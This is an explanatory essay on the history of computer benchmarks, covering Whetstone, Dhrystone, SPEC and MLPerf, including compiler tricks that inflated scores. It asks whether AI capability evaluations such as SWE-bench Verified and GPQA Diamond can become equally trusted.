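# Computer performance benchmarking from Whetstone and SPEC to MLPerf, and whether AI evaluation can follow it

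## What computer benchmarks measure and why AI evaluators look to them

A computer benchmark is one or more fixed tasks with a scoring rule, which people run on different computer systems to compare them. The name comes from the bench mark, a known point from which surveyors measure other locations. Buyers use benchmark results to choose between machines, engineers use them to choose between designs, and researchers use them to support claims in papers. Weicker (2002), in *Benchmarking*, writes that good benchmarks are expensive to develop and that computer makers' marketing departments mostly pay for them, directly or indirectly. Reinhold Weicker wrote Dhrystone, a popular benchmark of the 1980s, and worked for a computer manufacturer. Most of the trouble with benchmarks comes from their being both technical instruments and sales material.

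### The parts of a benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation founded in 1988, publishes the standard benchmarks for processors. Its current suite, SPEC CPU 2026, has 52 benchmarks, including a chess engine, a Python interpreter and a model of regional ocean currents. In its overview of the suite, SPEC explains what a useful benchmark needs.

A benchmark needs a workload, which is a strictly defined set of operations for the system to carry out. One of SPEC's workloads is a program that plays the board game Othello. A benchmark also needs a metric, a number that stands for performance. The usual metrics are the time the work takes, in seconds, and throughput, the number of jobs the system finishes in an hour. SPEC's reference machine, a server with a processor from 2019, took 37,556 seconds to run one version of the Othello program. Another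 system took 2,956 seconds, so it scored 37,556 / 2,956, or about 12.7.

A benchmark also needs a check that the output is correct. A program that runs into an error may skip half its work and appear to be twice as fast, so SPEC tries to validate the answers, within a tolerance that allows for harmless differences in rounding. The benchmark also needs run rules, which are written conditions on hardware, software, tuning and procedure that a tester must follow when running it and reporting the result. One SPEC rule requires the tester to run the whole suite either three times and report the median for each program, or twice and report the slower result. SPEC writes down even the rules that look obvious, because a change that one tester considers innocent may surprise another.

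The buyer's own software, running on the buyer's own data, is a better guide to a computer's performance than any standard benchmark, as SPEC acknowledges. But few buyers can move their software to every machine on the market, and some cannot let confidential data leave their premises. A standard benchmark is a substitute, and its usefulness depends on how closely its workload resembles the buyer's.

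### Why clock speed and MIPS do not settle which machine is faster

It might seem simpler to read the speed off the specification sheet. A processor works in ticks of a clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. The time that a program takes, however, depends on two further quantities:

time = number of instructions × clock ticks per instruction × length of a tick

The University of Vermont's *Basic performance metrics* (2025) compares two processors running a program of one billion instructions. Processor A has a 3 GHz clock (three billion ticks a second) and averages two ticks per instruction. Processor B has a 2 GHz clock but averages only 1.2 ticks per instruction. A finishes in 0.67 seconds and B in 0.60, so B is faster despite its slower clock.

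One fix is to count finished instructions instead of clock ticks, which gives a rating in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). This ranks the two processors correctly here, with 1,500 MIPS for A and 1,667 for B, but only because both execute the same number of instructions. Instruction counts often differ, partly because of the compiler.

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which a processor cannot execute directly. A compiler is the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The same source code has many correct translations, some much quicker to execute than others. Course slides from UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, take one program and one 500 MHz machine and change nothing but the compiler:

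| | Compiler 1 | Compiler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions executed | 7 billion | 12 billion |
| Clock ticks needed | 10 billion | 15 billion |
| Running time | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| MIPS rating | 350 | 400 |

The second translation contains five billion extra instructions of the simplest kind, which take one tick each. They raise the MIPS rating but make the user wait ten seconds longer. The clock speed is the same in both columns, so it can't be used to tell which translation is faster.

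Instruction rates are even harder to compare between different makes of processor, since one design may do in a single instruction what another does in several. Dixit, in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, likened comparing the instructions of two such designs to comparing Latin and Greek. Sellers still quoted MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and stretched the definition with "peak" ratings, which assume whatever mix of instructions runs fastest, even if the resulting program is useless. According to the textbook supplement *In More Depth*, peak figures made computers with Intel's i860 chip look more than five times as fast as one with the rival R3000, but the R3000 machine was about 15% faster on SPEC's programs. The unit itself was also unreliable. For four years, people widely believed that the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer, ran at 1 MIPS. Then Joel Emer, who worked for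 its manufacturer, measured it with many users sharing it and found a rate of 0.5. Later models that executed three million instructions a second were called 6-MIPS computers because they were six times as fast as the VAX-11/780.

### A score belongs to hardware and software together

Timing a real program avoids these absurdities, but the result depends on more than the processor. The compiler can matter enormously. SPEC gives the example of a benchmark that repeats a loop one billion times and never prints a result. A compiler is allowed to leave out work that doesn't affect the output, so if one compiler deletes the loop and another keeps it, the first appears to be a billion times faster. Dixit's list of what determines performance for the user also includes the operating system, the algorithms and the libraries (ready-made code that programs use).

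The same holds for the newest machines. In April 2026 Nvidia reported 2.7 times the throughput of six months earlier on one test in MLPerf, the main suite of speed tests for machine-learning systems. Nvidia said the hardware was the same and the whole gain came from software (The Decoder, 2026).

SPEC intends its CPU scores to depend on more than the processor, including the software, which mostly suits buyers because they will use the software too. But a seller who also writes the compiler can raise a score without changing the machine. That is ordinary progress if customers' programs also run faster, but if only the benchmark does, the score becomes less informative. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell which has happened.

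### Two meanings of "benchmark" in AI

In AI the word has two meanings, which are easy to confuse because both produce tables of model names and numbers.

The older meaning is system speed, or how fast a computer system runs a given model. MLPerf measures this kind of speed. MLCommons, the industry consortium that publishes MLPerf, describes the data-centre suite in *Benchmark Suite Results* as a measure of how fast systems process inputs and produce results with an already trained model. Each benchmark in the suite has a fixed dataset and a quality target, so a system cannot win by giving fast but poor answers.

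Capability evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines such a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that represents particular tasks or abilities and that a research community typically picks as a shared way to compare models. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks, and a model's score is the share it completes. Software tests run the model's code to check whether it works.

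Capability evaluations test the model itself, which speed benchmarks hold fixed. MLPerf treats the model as part of the workload and compares the chips and software that run it. SWE-bench Verified compares models, and faster chips don't earn a higher score. A speed benchmark requires correct output before a system's time counts, whereas a capability evaluation uses correctness as the score. This makes capability evaluations more fragile. A computer maker can know a SPEC program and its right answers for years, but the machine must still carry out the computation. A model that has seen the answers in its training data, which is known as contamination, may repeat them without being able to solve the problem.

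### The question for AI evaluation

AI evaluators look to hardware benchmarks because the computer industry faced a similar problem earlier. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, attribute SPEC's influence to the commercial question it addressed, which was what computer to buy. The computers were general-purpose machines, and nobody could list their future users and programs in advance. Large AI models are also general-purpose products whose buyers want a simple, credible number. Church and Alonso note that MLCommons has so far worked more on measuring speed than on measuring the quality users can expect from a model.

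The quality scores that AI companies publish are often not comparable. Arnav (2026), in *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, tracked how companies reported SWE-bench Verified scores across model releases. Anthropic tested one model on 489 of the 500 tasks and later models on all of them, and it changed the tools and the number of trials over time. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks. Google seems to have used the full set, with ten trials and its own selection of tools. Arnav, who wrote OpenAI's account of the benchmark's defects, does not allege cheating and attributes much of the inconsistency to the rush before a launch.

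A model's score can depend on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools and software through which it takes the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the software that operates the model shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores are more consistent on simpler tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, Epoch AI found that developers' own scores agreed with those of independent testers. Scores are least consistent when a model works through a long task with tools, which is also how buyers increasingly want to use it.

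In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with its rivals Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that it would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its focus is safety, so it would not necessarily produce capability scores that all three companies would accept.

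The computer industry has built performance measures that rival sellers accept, but AI evaluators have so far struggled to do the same. Could tests of what AI models can do become as durable and trusted, and would the same methods work?

### Five tests of success

Deciding whether AI evaluation can follow computer benchmarking requires a standard for a successful benchmark. Popularity is a poor standard, since MIPS was popular despite being a poor measure. SPEC (2016) lists relevance, reproducibility, fairness, verifiability and usability as criteria, and Weicker asks that a benchmark be portable, fair, relevant, easy to measure and easy to explain. These are mostly qualities to build into a benchmark at the start. The five tests below draw on them but concern what happens once sellers have a financial stake in the result.

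1. *Results can be reproduced.* Someone else who follows the run rules gets a similar score. SPEC asks for similar numbers, not identical ones, and wants the benchmark's guidelines to state how much variation to expect. This matters for small tests especially. When Epoch AI varied the prompts and settings for one model on GPQA Diamond, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and with only 198 questions that spread was within what chance could produce. A lead of three points on such a test is no lead.

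2. *Rivals accept them.* Companies that lose on the benchmark go on publishing results and do not walk away to make their own. According to Dixit, computer makers were for a long time unable or unwilling to agree on standard benchmarks, which made it virtually impossible for customers to compare competing systems.

3. *Gaming is caught or contained.* Gaming means raising the score without a comparable gain for users. Where sales depend on a number, some sellers will try it, so the evidence to look for is whether anyone detects the trick, how long that takes, and whether the score is worth anything afterwards. Automatic checks can help with part of this. SPEC's criteria include checks during the run for compliance with the rules, and detection of results that someone has altered by hand.

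4. *Scores stay comparable over the years.* A buyer or a historian can set this year's product against one from ten years ago. Benchmarks age, though, and their owners replace them. SPEC offers no formula for converting a score on its 2017 suite into one on its 2026 suite. AI tests age faster still: the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, already files GPQA Diamond and a test with the name Humanity's Last Exam under "legacy" evaluations.

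5. *Scores predict what users experience.* The machine with the higher score finishes the customer's work sooner, or the model with the higher score does the customer's work better. This is the purpose of the whole exercise and probably the hardest of the five to verify, because users differ and few of them measure anything.

A benchmark can meet some of these criteria and fail others, and meeting one may make another harder to meet. Replacing the programs in a suite makes old tricks useless, but it also makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Epoch AI describes a similar trade-off for tests in which models use tools. Using one standard setup for every model makes the comparison fair, but finding out the most a model can do requires the leading commercial products, each with its own software, and those are harder to compare and reproduce.

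## Whetstone and Dhrystone, programs written to be typical

A scientific computer of the 1970s ran thousands of different programs. A synthetic benchmark is a single small program written to stand in for them. It imitates how often real programs do each kind of operation, such as multiplying two numbers or calling a procedure (a named block of code that other parts of a program can run), but the values it computes are of no use. The two most popular synthetic benchmarks were Whetstone, published in 1976, and Dhrystone, published in 1984.

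### Counting what programs do

Whetstone's statistics came from programs that scientists at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and Oxford University wrote in the language ALGOL 60. The scientists ran these programs on the Whetstone system, which translated each program into simple intermediate instructions and carried these out one at a time. Brian Wichmann of NPL altered the system so that it also counted the instructions. *Some Statistics from Algol Programs* (Wichmann, 1970) covers 949 programs, which executed 155 million instructions in total.

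The sample was typical only of scientists testing unfinished code at two British institutions. Only about 200 of the 949 programs were distinct, and the others were reruns. NPL's scientists used the Whetstone system while developing a program and a different compiler once it was finished. Only 54% of the programs in the sample ended without an error, and Wichmann expected finished programs to behave differently.

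### A program that compilers could not skip

In *A synthetic benchmark*, Curnow and Wichmann (1976) describe how they turned these counts into one program. Their first attempt combined some basic ALGOL statements that Wichmann had already timed on about 50 machines. When they translated it into FORTRAN and used optimising compilers, large parts of the program never ran. The compilers had removed work that did not affect the output, as the compiler did with the loop in SPEC's example. This is known as dead-code elimination. It is useful for ordinary programs, but it can remove the work that a benchmark is meant to time.

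Curnow and Wichmann concluded that a benchmark should be "complex enough to seem typical when presented to an intelligent compiler". They admitted they could not fully achieve this, because nobody had enough information about how real programs were structured. But they could make sure that a compiler had no logical grounds for leaving work out.

They built the new program from modules, which were short loops that each exercised one feature of the language, such as procedure calls or trigonometric functions. Each module had to be a genuine calculation that could repeat indefinitely without its numbers growing too large, and preferably one that gave a different result each time. One module recalculates four numbers from each other over and over, starting with:

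x1 = (x1 + x2 + x3 − x4) × 0.5

With a multiplier of 0.5, all four numbers would settle at 1 and stop changing, so Curnow and Wichmann used 0.499975. The program also prints the results of every module so that the compiler has to keep calculations whose results would otherwise go unused.

### Fitting the program to the counts

It remained to decide how often each module should run. In the 949 programs, for example, 129 of every thousand instructions fetched a whole-number variable and about 36 multiplied two numbers. Curnow and Wichmann combined some of the rarer instructions and ended up with 25 frequencies to match, which covered over 95% of everything the programs had executed. They had ten modules. If module m uses instruction i a total of a(i,m) times per run, and f(i) is the target for that instruction, they needed repetition counts n(1) to n(10) such that, for each of the 25 instructions:

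n(1) × a(i,1) + n(2) × a(i,2) + … + n(10) × a(i,10) ≈ f(i)

With 25 conditions and only ten numbers to choose, no exact solution existed. The standard method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Here it gave some modules negative counts, which no program can run. It also weighted every instruction equally, regardless of how much time real programs spent on it. Curnow and Wichmann therefore searched again, ruling out negative counts and weighting each instruction by the total time it took. Two modules dropped out with a count of zero. The other eight matched the 25 frequencies with a weighted deviation of 15%, which Curnow and Wichmann considered satisfactory. In the finished program, the procedure-call module runs 8,990 times for every 120 runs of one of the array modules.

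### One computer with scores from 72 to 521

Curnow and Wichmann then ran equivalent versions of the program on one computer, an IBM 360/65, with different languages and compilers. The speeds are in thousands of Whetstone instructions per second:

| Compiler | Speed |
|---|---|
| ALGOL F | 72 |
| PL/I F | 372 |
| FORTRAN H, no optimisation | 409 |
| FORTRAN G | 430 |
| PL/I optimising compiler | 443 |
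| FORTRAN H, full optimisation | 521 |

The fastest result is seven times as fast as the slowest, on the same hardware. Users got some benefits in return for some of the lost speed. The ALGOL version checked every array access for errors, which the others did not, and its compiler needed only a tenth of the processor time of the PL/I optimiser.

The safeguards against skipping seem to have worked. Curnow and Wichmann examined the machine code that most of the compilers produced and found that the optimisers had gained little by rearranging the program's logic. FORTRAN H produced faster code than FORTRAN G mainly by using fewer instructions, and it was also good at keeping values in registers, the processor's own very fast storage. Ordinary programs might benefit from both. Even so, the choice of language could change which computer looked better. Across twelve computers, relative speeds differed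 between the ALGOL and FORTRAN versions by a factor of two on average, so a machine that was twice as fast as another in FORTRAN might only match it in ALGOL.

Curnow and Wichmann named other limits. They could not check the benchmark against the original programs. It represented only small scientific programs, and it used too little memory to test how well a machine handled large amounts of code or data. Later critics added that it relied too heavily on functions such as sines and square roots. Whetstone nevertheless stayed in use into the 1990s. According to *Design of the Whetstone benchmark* (2023), more than 85% of published results used FORTRAN, although the statistics behind the program came from ALGOL.

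### Dhrystone and its dead code

Whetstone suits scientific work, which uses many fractional numbers. Weicker, then at Siemens, wrote Dhrystone for systems software such as editors and operating systems, which mostly handles whole numbers and text. The name is a pun on Whetstone. His 1984 article, *Dhrystone*, presented 100 statements in the language Ada, balanced by type of statement, type of data and where the data is stored. The score is how many times per second the computer runs through them. Good Ada compilers were rare, so most people used a C translation that Rick Richardson distributed over Usenet, a network of online discussion groups.

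Dhrystone adopted Whetstone's statistical method but not its defences against compiler optimization. In *Re: "Unoptimizing" Dhrystone* (1987), Earl Killian of the chip maker MIPS Computer Systems pointed out that Whetstone reads input, which prevents a compiler from doing the whole computation in advance, and that it prints its results and uses every value it computes. Dhrystone did none of this, and Killian called it a step backward. Weicker had seen part of the difficulty. In his user's guide, *Measurements with the "Dhrystone" Benchmark Program* (1984), he wrote that he saw no reasonable way to produce results that a tester could easily check while keeping the program's statistical balance.

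Two statements from the original, in simplified form, show what could go wrong:

```
start the clock
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    flag = flag OR other_flag
    copy "DHRYSTONE PROGRAM, 2'ND STRING" into text
stop the clock
```

Nothing reads `flag` afterwards, so a compiler can delete the third line. According to *In More Depth*, optimising compilers could easily discard 25% of Dhrystone's code.

The fourth line copies a string, or piece of text. A string in C can have any length and ends with a zero byte, so the general copying routine checks every byte to see whether it is the last. This takes 31 steps for these 30 characters and their end marker. When the length is known in advance, the compiler can generate code that copies four bytes at a time and finishes in eight steps.

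This affected the score because Dhrystone spends so much of its time on strings. Weicker (1989), in *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance*, measured that share at 23% in C on a VAX-11/785 minicomputer, but only 10% in Pascal, where the compiler knows how long the strings are. MIPS Computer Systems reported 34% for its R3000 processor. If the R3000 had handled strings instantly, its Dhrystone score would have risen by about half. Weicker conceded that the strings in Dhrystone were longer than average and that string operations were over-represented.

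*In More Depth* describes a C compiler option that took advantage of this by replacing the string copy with a loop that moved a fixed number of words (a word is the block of bytes a processor handles at once). The option also assumed that both the original and the copy began at a word boundary. It improved Dhrystone's performance by 20% to 30%, but an estimated 99.70% to 99.98% of typical string copies could not have used it.

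Dhrystone scores could be distorted even without a trick. Killian found that Dhrystone executed about 15 instructions per procedure call on a VAX, whereas the call-heavy real programs he had studied averaged 50. On one VAX model, a faster way of calling procedures raised the Dhrystone score of a Pascal compiler's output by 70%, from 8,200 to 14,000. The same change made the compiler itself, a real program, only 20% faster. Matching the frequencies of statements in source code had not been enough to make the benchmark behave like real software.

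### Which optimisations are fair

Weicker did not object to optimisation itself. A computer maker may write the string routines by hand in assembly language (a readable form of the processor's instructions), because real programs use them too and will also run faster. A compiler may insert a string routine's code directly into the program instead of calling it, since the C standard allows this. It may even copy Dhrystone's string several bytes at a time, because the string is written out in the source code, so the compiler can see its length and decide where to store it.

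Dhrystone's string comparison procedure receives only the addresses of two strings, not their length or position. If a compiler makes assumptions about these, its code will give correct results on Dhrystone but wrong ones on other programs. Weicker wrote that a "Dhrystone switch", a compiler option that generates code that may fail in some circumstances, was inappropriate for benchmark comparisons. Usenet users had reported that some C compilers had one, but he could not verify this.

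His main test is whether the translation stays correct for every program. The option in *In More Depth* fails this test if it applies its assumptions without checking them. A compiler that checked each copy and used the shortcut only where it was safe might have gained about as much on Dhrystone without breaking anything. But an optimisation can pass this test and still be useless outside the benchmark. SPEC later introduced a rule against benchmark specials to exclude such optimisations.

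### Version 2 and the ban on inlining

*Dhrystone Benchmark* (Weicker, 1988) introduced a second version to stop compilers from deleting so much of the code. Version 2.0 appeared in March 1988, and version 2.1 soon corrected a few minor faults. The program now printed its main variables at the end, and the statement with `flag` stored its result in a variable that other parts of the program could read. Weicker also added statements to branches that never run. A compiler usually cannot tell that they never run, so it has to keep any values they would need.

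He kept the overlong strings because he thought a substantially different program under the same name would cause more confusion than it was worth. He also acknowledged that compilers could still remove some statements, and advised users to inspect the machine code.

Under version 2's ground rules, testers had to compile the program's two files separately, as programmers do with large projects, and reports were supposed to state the level of optimisation. The rules also banned inlining, or replacing a procedure call with a copy of the procedure's code. Inlining is a correct optimisation that often speeds up real programs, but Weicker banned it because the share of procedure calls was part of the statistical profile that Dhrystone was meant to imitate. The procedures are also so simple that, according to *In More Depth*, a compiler could inline them all with almost no increase in code size.

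In July 1992 Barber, in *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited*, showed how much these choices mattered. He compiled the older version 1.1 with his company's C compiler at increasing levels of optimisation:

| Optimisation | Instructions per pass |
|---|---|
| Local only | 680 |
| Variables also kept in registers | 461 |
| Standard optimisation of whole procedures added | 407 |
| Inlining and full optimisation | 297 |

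In theory the last figure could be zero, since the program reads no input and a perfect compiler could work out everything beforehand.

Milton Barber sold optimising compilers, and he did not think that any of this was cheating. The same techniques made 20 programs in SPEC's 1992 suite between 15% and 327% faster. He objected to presenting the result as a property of the machine. In about 1985 a group at the computer company Intergraph had measured 1,757 Dhrystone passes a second on a VAX-11/780, the supposed 1-MIPS machine. Sellers therefore divided their own scores by 1,757 and called the result MIPS. This compared a modern compiler's output with that of a compiler from 1985, and a seller could reach almost any figure by turning up the optimisation. Barber's defence of the compilers is convincing, but his own results are a reason not to rely on Dhrystone. If the benefit of optimisation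 varies that much between real programs, customers cannot use one small program to predict the performance they will get.

### Rules without an owner

Nobody could enforce Weicker's rules. Alan Weiss (2002) noted in *Dhrystone Benchmark* that no organisation certified the results or controlled the source code, and that sellers did not have to disclose their compiler settings. Some sellers kept quoting version 1.1. Some compilers inlined procedures even when the user had told them not to, and the only way to find out was to read the machine code. Weiss had a reason to want Dhrystone gone, because he ran the certification laboratory for rival benchmarks from EEMBC, an industry consortium for embedded processors (the small processors inside products such as cars and printers).

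The confusion over versions was much older. Mashey (1987), in *Re: Dhrystone and Dhampstone*, found that IBM's figure of 6,500 for its new PC/RT came from version 1.0, which gave scores about 15% higher than version 1.1. The comparable figure for version 1.1 was about 5,500. Mashey also worked for MIPS Computer Systems and openly acknowledged his interest in the matter. He argued against the opposite remedy, banning optimising compilers, and compared it to making cars race with their turbochargers switched off.

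Weiss did find that companies could follow the rules. The chip designers ARM and MIPS Technologies gave him their tools and code, and he reproduced their scores exactly. The ARM processor scored 1.35 per megahertz of clock speed and the MIPS processor 1.37. Their scores were nearly equal despite large differences between the processors. The MIPS processor worked with 64 bits at a time and had a dedicated unit for multiplication and division. The ARM processor worked with 32 bits and lacked that unit, but it could run Java programs in hardware.

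Weicker warned in 1989 that "the very success of a benchmark program is a danger", because people may tune their compilers or hardware to it, which makes it less useful. Dunn, in *Dhrystone cynicism*, wrote that he had seen compiler writers do this to sell compilers or machines. Bays (1988), in *Re: Dhrystone 2.1*, worried that this hurt everyone else, because engineers speeding up Dhrystone were not speeding up ordinary programs. SPEC turned to real programs. Weicker welcomed its plan for a standard set of public benchmarks and later helped run the SPEC committee responsible for them.

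### Dhrystone in embedded processors today

Dhrystone no longer matters much for servers and PCs, but makers of embedded processors still quote it, in DMIPS (Dhrystone MIPS) per megahertz. In an example from ARM (2011), a board running at 18.5 MHz completed 40,601 passes a second, which is 40,601 / 1,757 = 23.1 DMIPS, or 1.25 DMIPS per megahertz. ARM advises against using Dhrystone in the same document.

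SiFive's *Dhrystone Performance Tuning on the Freedom Platform* (2019) shows how much a score still depends on the rules. SiFive, a processor designer, publishes both a "Legal" score, which follows Weicker's rules, and a "Best Effort" score. Its E31 processor scored 1.61 DMIPS per megahertz under the rules and 2.53 on the same hardware with inlining and optimisation across files. A special instruction for comparing strings would have raised the score to 2.78, but SiFive left the instruction out of the product because few customers' programs were likely to benefit. Publishing both scores is more honest than most of what Weiss described, though it depends entirely on the company's goodwill.

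Several attempts to replace Dhrystone have fallen short. EEMBC promoted its own suites for years before releasing CoreMark, a free alternative, in 2009 (Halfhill, 2009, *EEMBC's Dhrystone Killer*). The subtitle of the paper on Embench, a newer free suite, calls Dhrystone's demise "long overdue and deserved".

People still use Dhrystone partly because old scores are available for comparison. The designers of a processor based on RISC-V, a free instruction set, explained that people kept asking how it compared with Arm's processors, and Dhrystone scores were the only public figures they could easily use. Arm still quotes Dhrystone scores for its Cortex-M85, and these still depend on the compiler. In a thread on Arm's forum, *what is the dhrystone dmips number for gcc compiler fopr m85 core*, a user of the free compiler GCC reported getting less than half the score that Arm claims with its own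 compiler.

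## The first SPEC suite and its matrix300 program

Dhrystone had no owner to enforce its rules. In the autumn of 1988, Apollo, Hewlett-Packard (HP), MIPS Computer Systems and Sun Microsystems founded SPEC to own the next benchmark. The four companies were competitors that sold workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists. A trade newspaper, *Electronic Engineering Times*, helped them found the organisation. SPEC originally stood for Systems Performance Evaluation Cooperative.

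### Why rivals agreed on a test

The news service Tech Monitor reported that the newspaper's editor, Steve Weitzner, described benchmarking at the time as a battleground where companies had to defend their machines by showing them in a favourable light. John Mashey of MIPS, one of SPEC's founders, recalls in SPEC's history of its first thirty years that performance engineers and system architects were "so sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks". No company could easily stop inflating its figures on its own, because honest figures look poor beside a competitor's inflated ones.

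In *gcc as benchmark?*, a collection of his Usenet posts, Mashey (1995) explains that SPEC's members agreed that each would publish its measured scores with enough detail for competitors to examine them. He was annoyed when a user reported that Sun was showing scores for its new machines only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement. If one seller can win orders with private scores while its rivals' published scores are open to criticism, the rivals have little reason to keep publishing.

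Letting sellers write the test for their own products carried an obvious risk. In a video for SPEC's anniversary, Mashey discusses the founding in terms of foxes and hen houses. The main protection was that competing sellers would look for each other's tricks. They also had to agree on the suite's contents. According to Dixit, a program needed a two-thirds majority of the steering committee, followed by 30 to 60 days of testing and a vote of the whole membership.

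### Ten programs and a mistake about one of them

In June 1989, engineers from seven companies, by now including IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and Motorola, spent a week at MIPS trying to make 24 candidate programs run on every company's machines. Novak (1989) reported in *SPEC Bench-a-Thon* that they got 11 to work.

One of the failures was Timberwolf, a program that arranges the components of a chip. It ran on every machine but produced two or three different layouts, all valid, depending on the machine. Some of its yes-or-no decisions depended on the last digit of a fractional number, which the machines rounded differently. SPEC wanted output that a computer could check automatically, so its engineers eventually gave up on the program.

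The first suite came out in October 1989 with ten programs. SPEC supplied them as source code, because the members' processors used different instructions and a ready-compiled program would have run on only some of them. This made the compiler part of what the suite measured. The reference machine was the VAX-11/780, the minicomputer that people had wrongly believed to run at 1 MIPS. Dixit lists its running times:

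| Program | What it does | Seconds on the VAX |
|---|---|---|
| gcc | compiles C programs | 1,482 |
| espresso | simplifies logic circuits | 2,266 |
| li | interprets the language LISP | 6,206 |
| eqntott | turns logical equations into truth tables | 1,101 |
| spice | simulates electronic circuits | 23,951 |
| doduc | simulates part of a nuclear reactor | 1,863 |
| nasa7 | runs seven numerical routines from NASA | 20,093 |
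| matrix300 | multiplies matrices | 4,525 |
| fpppp | does calculations in quantum chemistry | 3,038 |
| tomcatv | generates meshes for shapes such as aerofoils | 2,649 |

SPEC classed the first four as integer programs, which work mostly with whole numbers, and the other six as floating-point programs, which work heavily with fractional ones.

Using real programs did not guarantee realistic work. At their first meeting, the founders agreed within a minute that spice was an ideal floating-point benchmark. Most realistic circuits for it to simulate were proprietary, and the ones SPEC could use ran too quickly to time well. A member offered a much longer run, and the group accepted it without analysing it because everyone "knew" what spice did. That run turned out to be almost entirely integer work, and Dixit puts floating-point computation at about 4% of its running time. Mashey's verdict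 was "Shame on us", because the group included some very experienced performance analysts.

### From ten running times to one score

For each program, SPEC divides the reference machine's time by the tested machine's time, as in the Othello example, and calls the result the SPECratio. A workstation that finished matrix300 in about 45 seconds had a SPECratio of 100. SPEC then combined the ten ratios into a single score, the SPECmark, by taking their geometric mean:

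SPECmark = (ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio 10)^(1/10)

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, has a serious flaw when the things to average are ratios. Suppose that two machines run two programs:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Total | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds |

If A is the reference machine, A's ratios are both 1 and B's are 0.1 and 10. The arithmetic mean of B's ratios is 5.05, so B seems about five times as fast as A. If B is the reference, the same calculation makes A seem about five times as fast as B. The geometric mean gives both machines a score of 1 whichever is the reference, since the square root of 0.1 × 10 is 1.

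This holds for any number of programs. Dividing A's SPECratio on a program by B's gives

(reference time / A's time) ÷ (reference time / B's time) = B's time / A's time

and the reference time cancels out. The geometric mean of these quotients equals A's score divided by B's. A different reference machine would change every score on the suite, but it would not change how many times faster one machine appeared than another. For a group of rivals this was a useful property, because one of them, DEC, had made the VAX.

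The table also illustrates the main objection to the geometric mean. The two machines get equal scores, but running each program once takes 1,001 seconds on A and only 110 on B. Equal percentage improvements raise the score equally, so halving the time of the one-second program helps A's score as much as halving the time of the 1,000-second program, although the first saves half a second and the second saves 500 seconds. Dixit acknowledged that experts were split, with some preferring a weighted arithmetic mean.

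Hough (1991), in *Suggestions for SPEC 3.0 CPU Performance Evaluation Suite*, defended SPEC's choice of the geometric mean. He agreed that total time is the right measure for people who run a fixed series of tasks and must wait for all to finish. Other users have a permanent backlog and care about how many jobs of each kind they can complete. For them, doubling the speed of a short program matters as much as doubling the speed of a long one. Most users have some of each kind of work, and Hough considered the geometric mean the most neutral summary for this mixed audience, as long as SPEC also published the individual ratios.

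SPEC's own programs give another reason not to add up the times. The VAX took about 67,000 seconds to run the whole suite, and spice alone took 36% of that. A total would have given the most weight to spice, an unrepresentative run that SPEC had picked because it was long. Equal weights are also arbitrary, but they do not depend on the size of the input that SPEC happened to find.

So the geometric mean is a reasonable way to compare machines for unknown buyers, but it does not predict how long any of them will wait. A buyer who knows how often each program will run should weight each program's running time by that frequency. In a later paper on this "war of means", Mashey also distinguishes analyzing a particular workload from analyzing relative performance, which is what SPEC does.

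### How cache blocking sped up matrix300

Matrix300 only multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. According to the textbook supplement *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, it spends 99% of its time in a single line of code. SPEC included it to stress the memory system.

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and very fast memory. When a number is not in the cache, the processor has to wait for the much slower main memory. Each matrix in matrix300 has 300 rows and 300 columns. At eight bytes per number, it takes up 720,000 bytes, about eleven times the capacity of the data cache in an IBM POWERstation 550.

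Multiplying two matrices means combining every row of the first with every column of the second. A simple program reads the entire second matrix once for each row of the first, 300 times in total. By the time the program uses a number again, the cache has replaced it with others, so the processor spends much of its time waiting.

Cache blocking changes the order of the work. The program divides the matrices into squares small enough to fit in the cache, for example 30 by 30 numbers, and uses each square of the second matrix for 30 rows of the first before fetching the next. It therefore reads the second matrix from main memory 10 times instead of 300. It still performs 27 million multiplications, but the processor rarely has to wait for the numbers.

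Programmers had used such techniques on supercomputers. A company called Kuck & Associates sold a preprocessor, KAP, that applied them automatically by rewriting a FORTRAN program before the compiler translated it. Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, wrote that KAP could multiply the SPECratio of matrix300 by five or more. Hough reported even larger gains from compiler technology of this kind:

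| Machine | Old ratio | New ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 550 | 100 | 730 | 7 times |
| HP 730 | 36 | 510 | 14 times |

The IBM machine now finished matrix300 in about six seconds instead of 45. Eight of the other nine programs ran at practically the same speed as before. The exception was nasa7, which also contains a matrix multiplication.

### What one program did to the overall score

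The SPECmark is the geometric mean of ten ratios, so if one ratio rises and the others stay the same, the score is multiplied by the tenth root of the gain. A fivefold gain on matrix300 added 17% to the SPECmark, since 5^(1/10) is about 1.17, and a tenfold gain added 26%. HP's fourteenfold gain, which came from better compilation of one line of code, added 30%. Dixit's tables show the same difference in SPECmark between HP's 50 MHz model 720 and its faster 66 MHz model 750.

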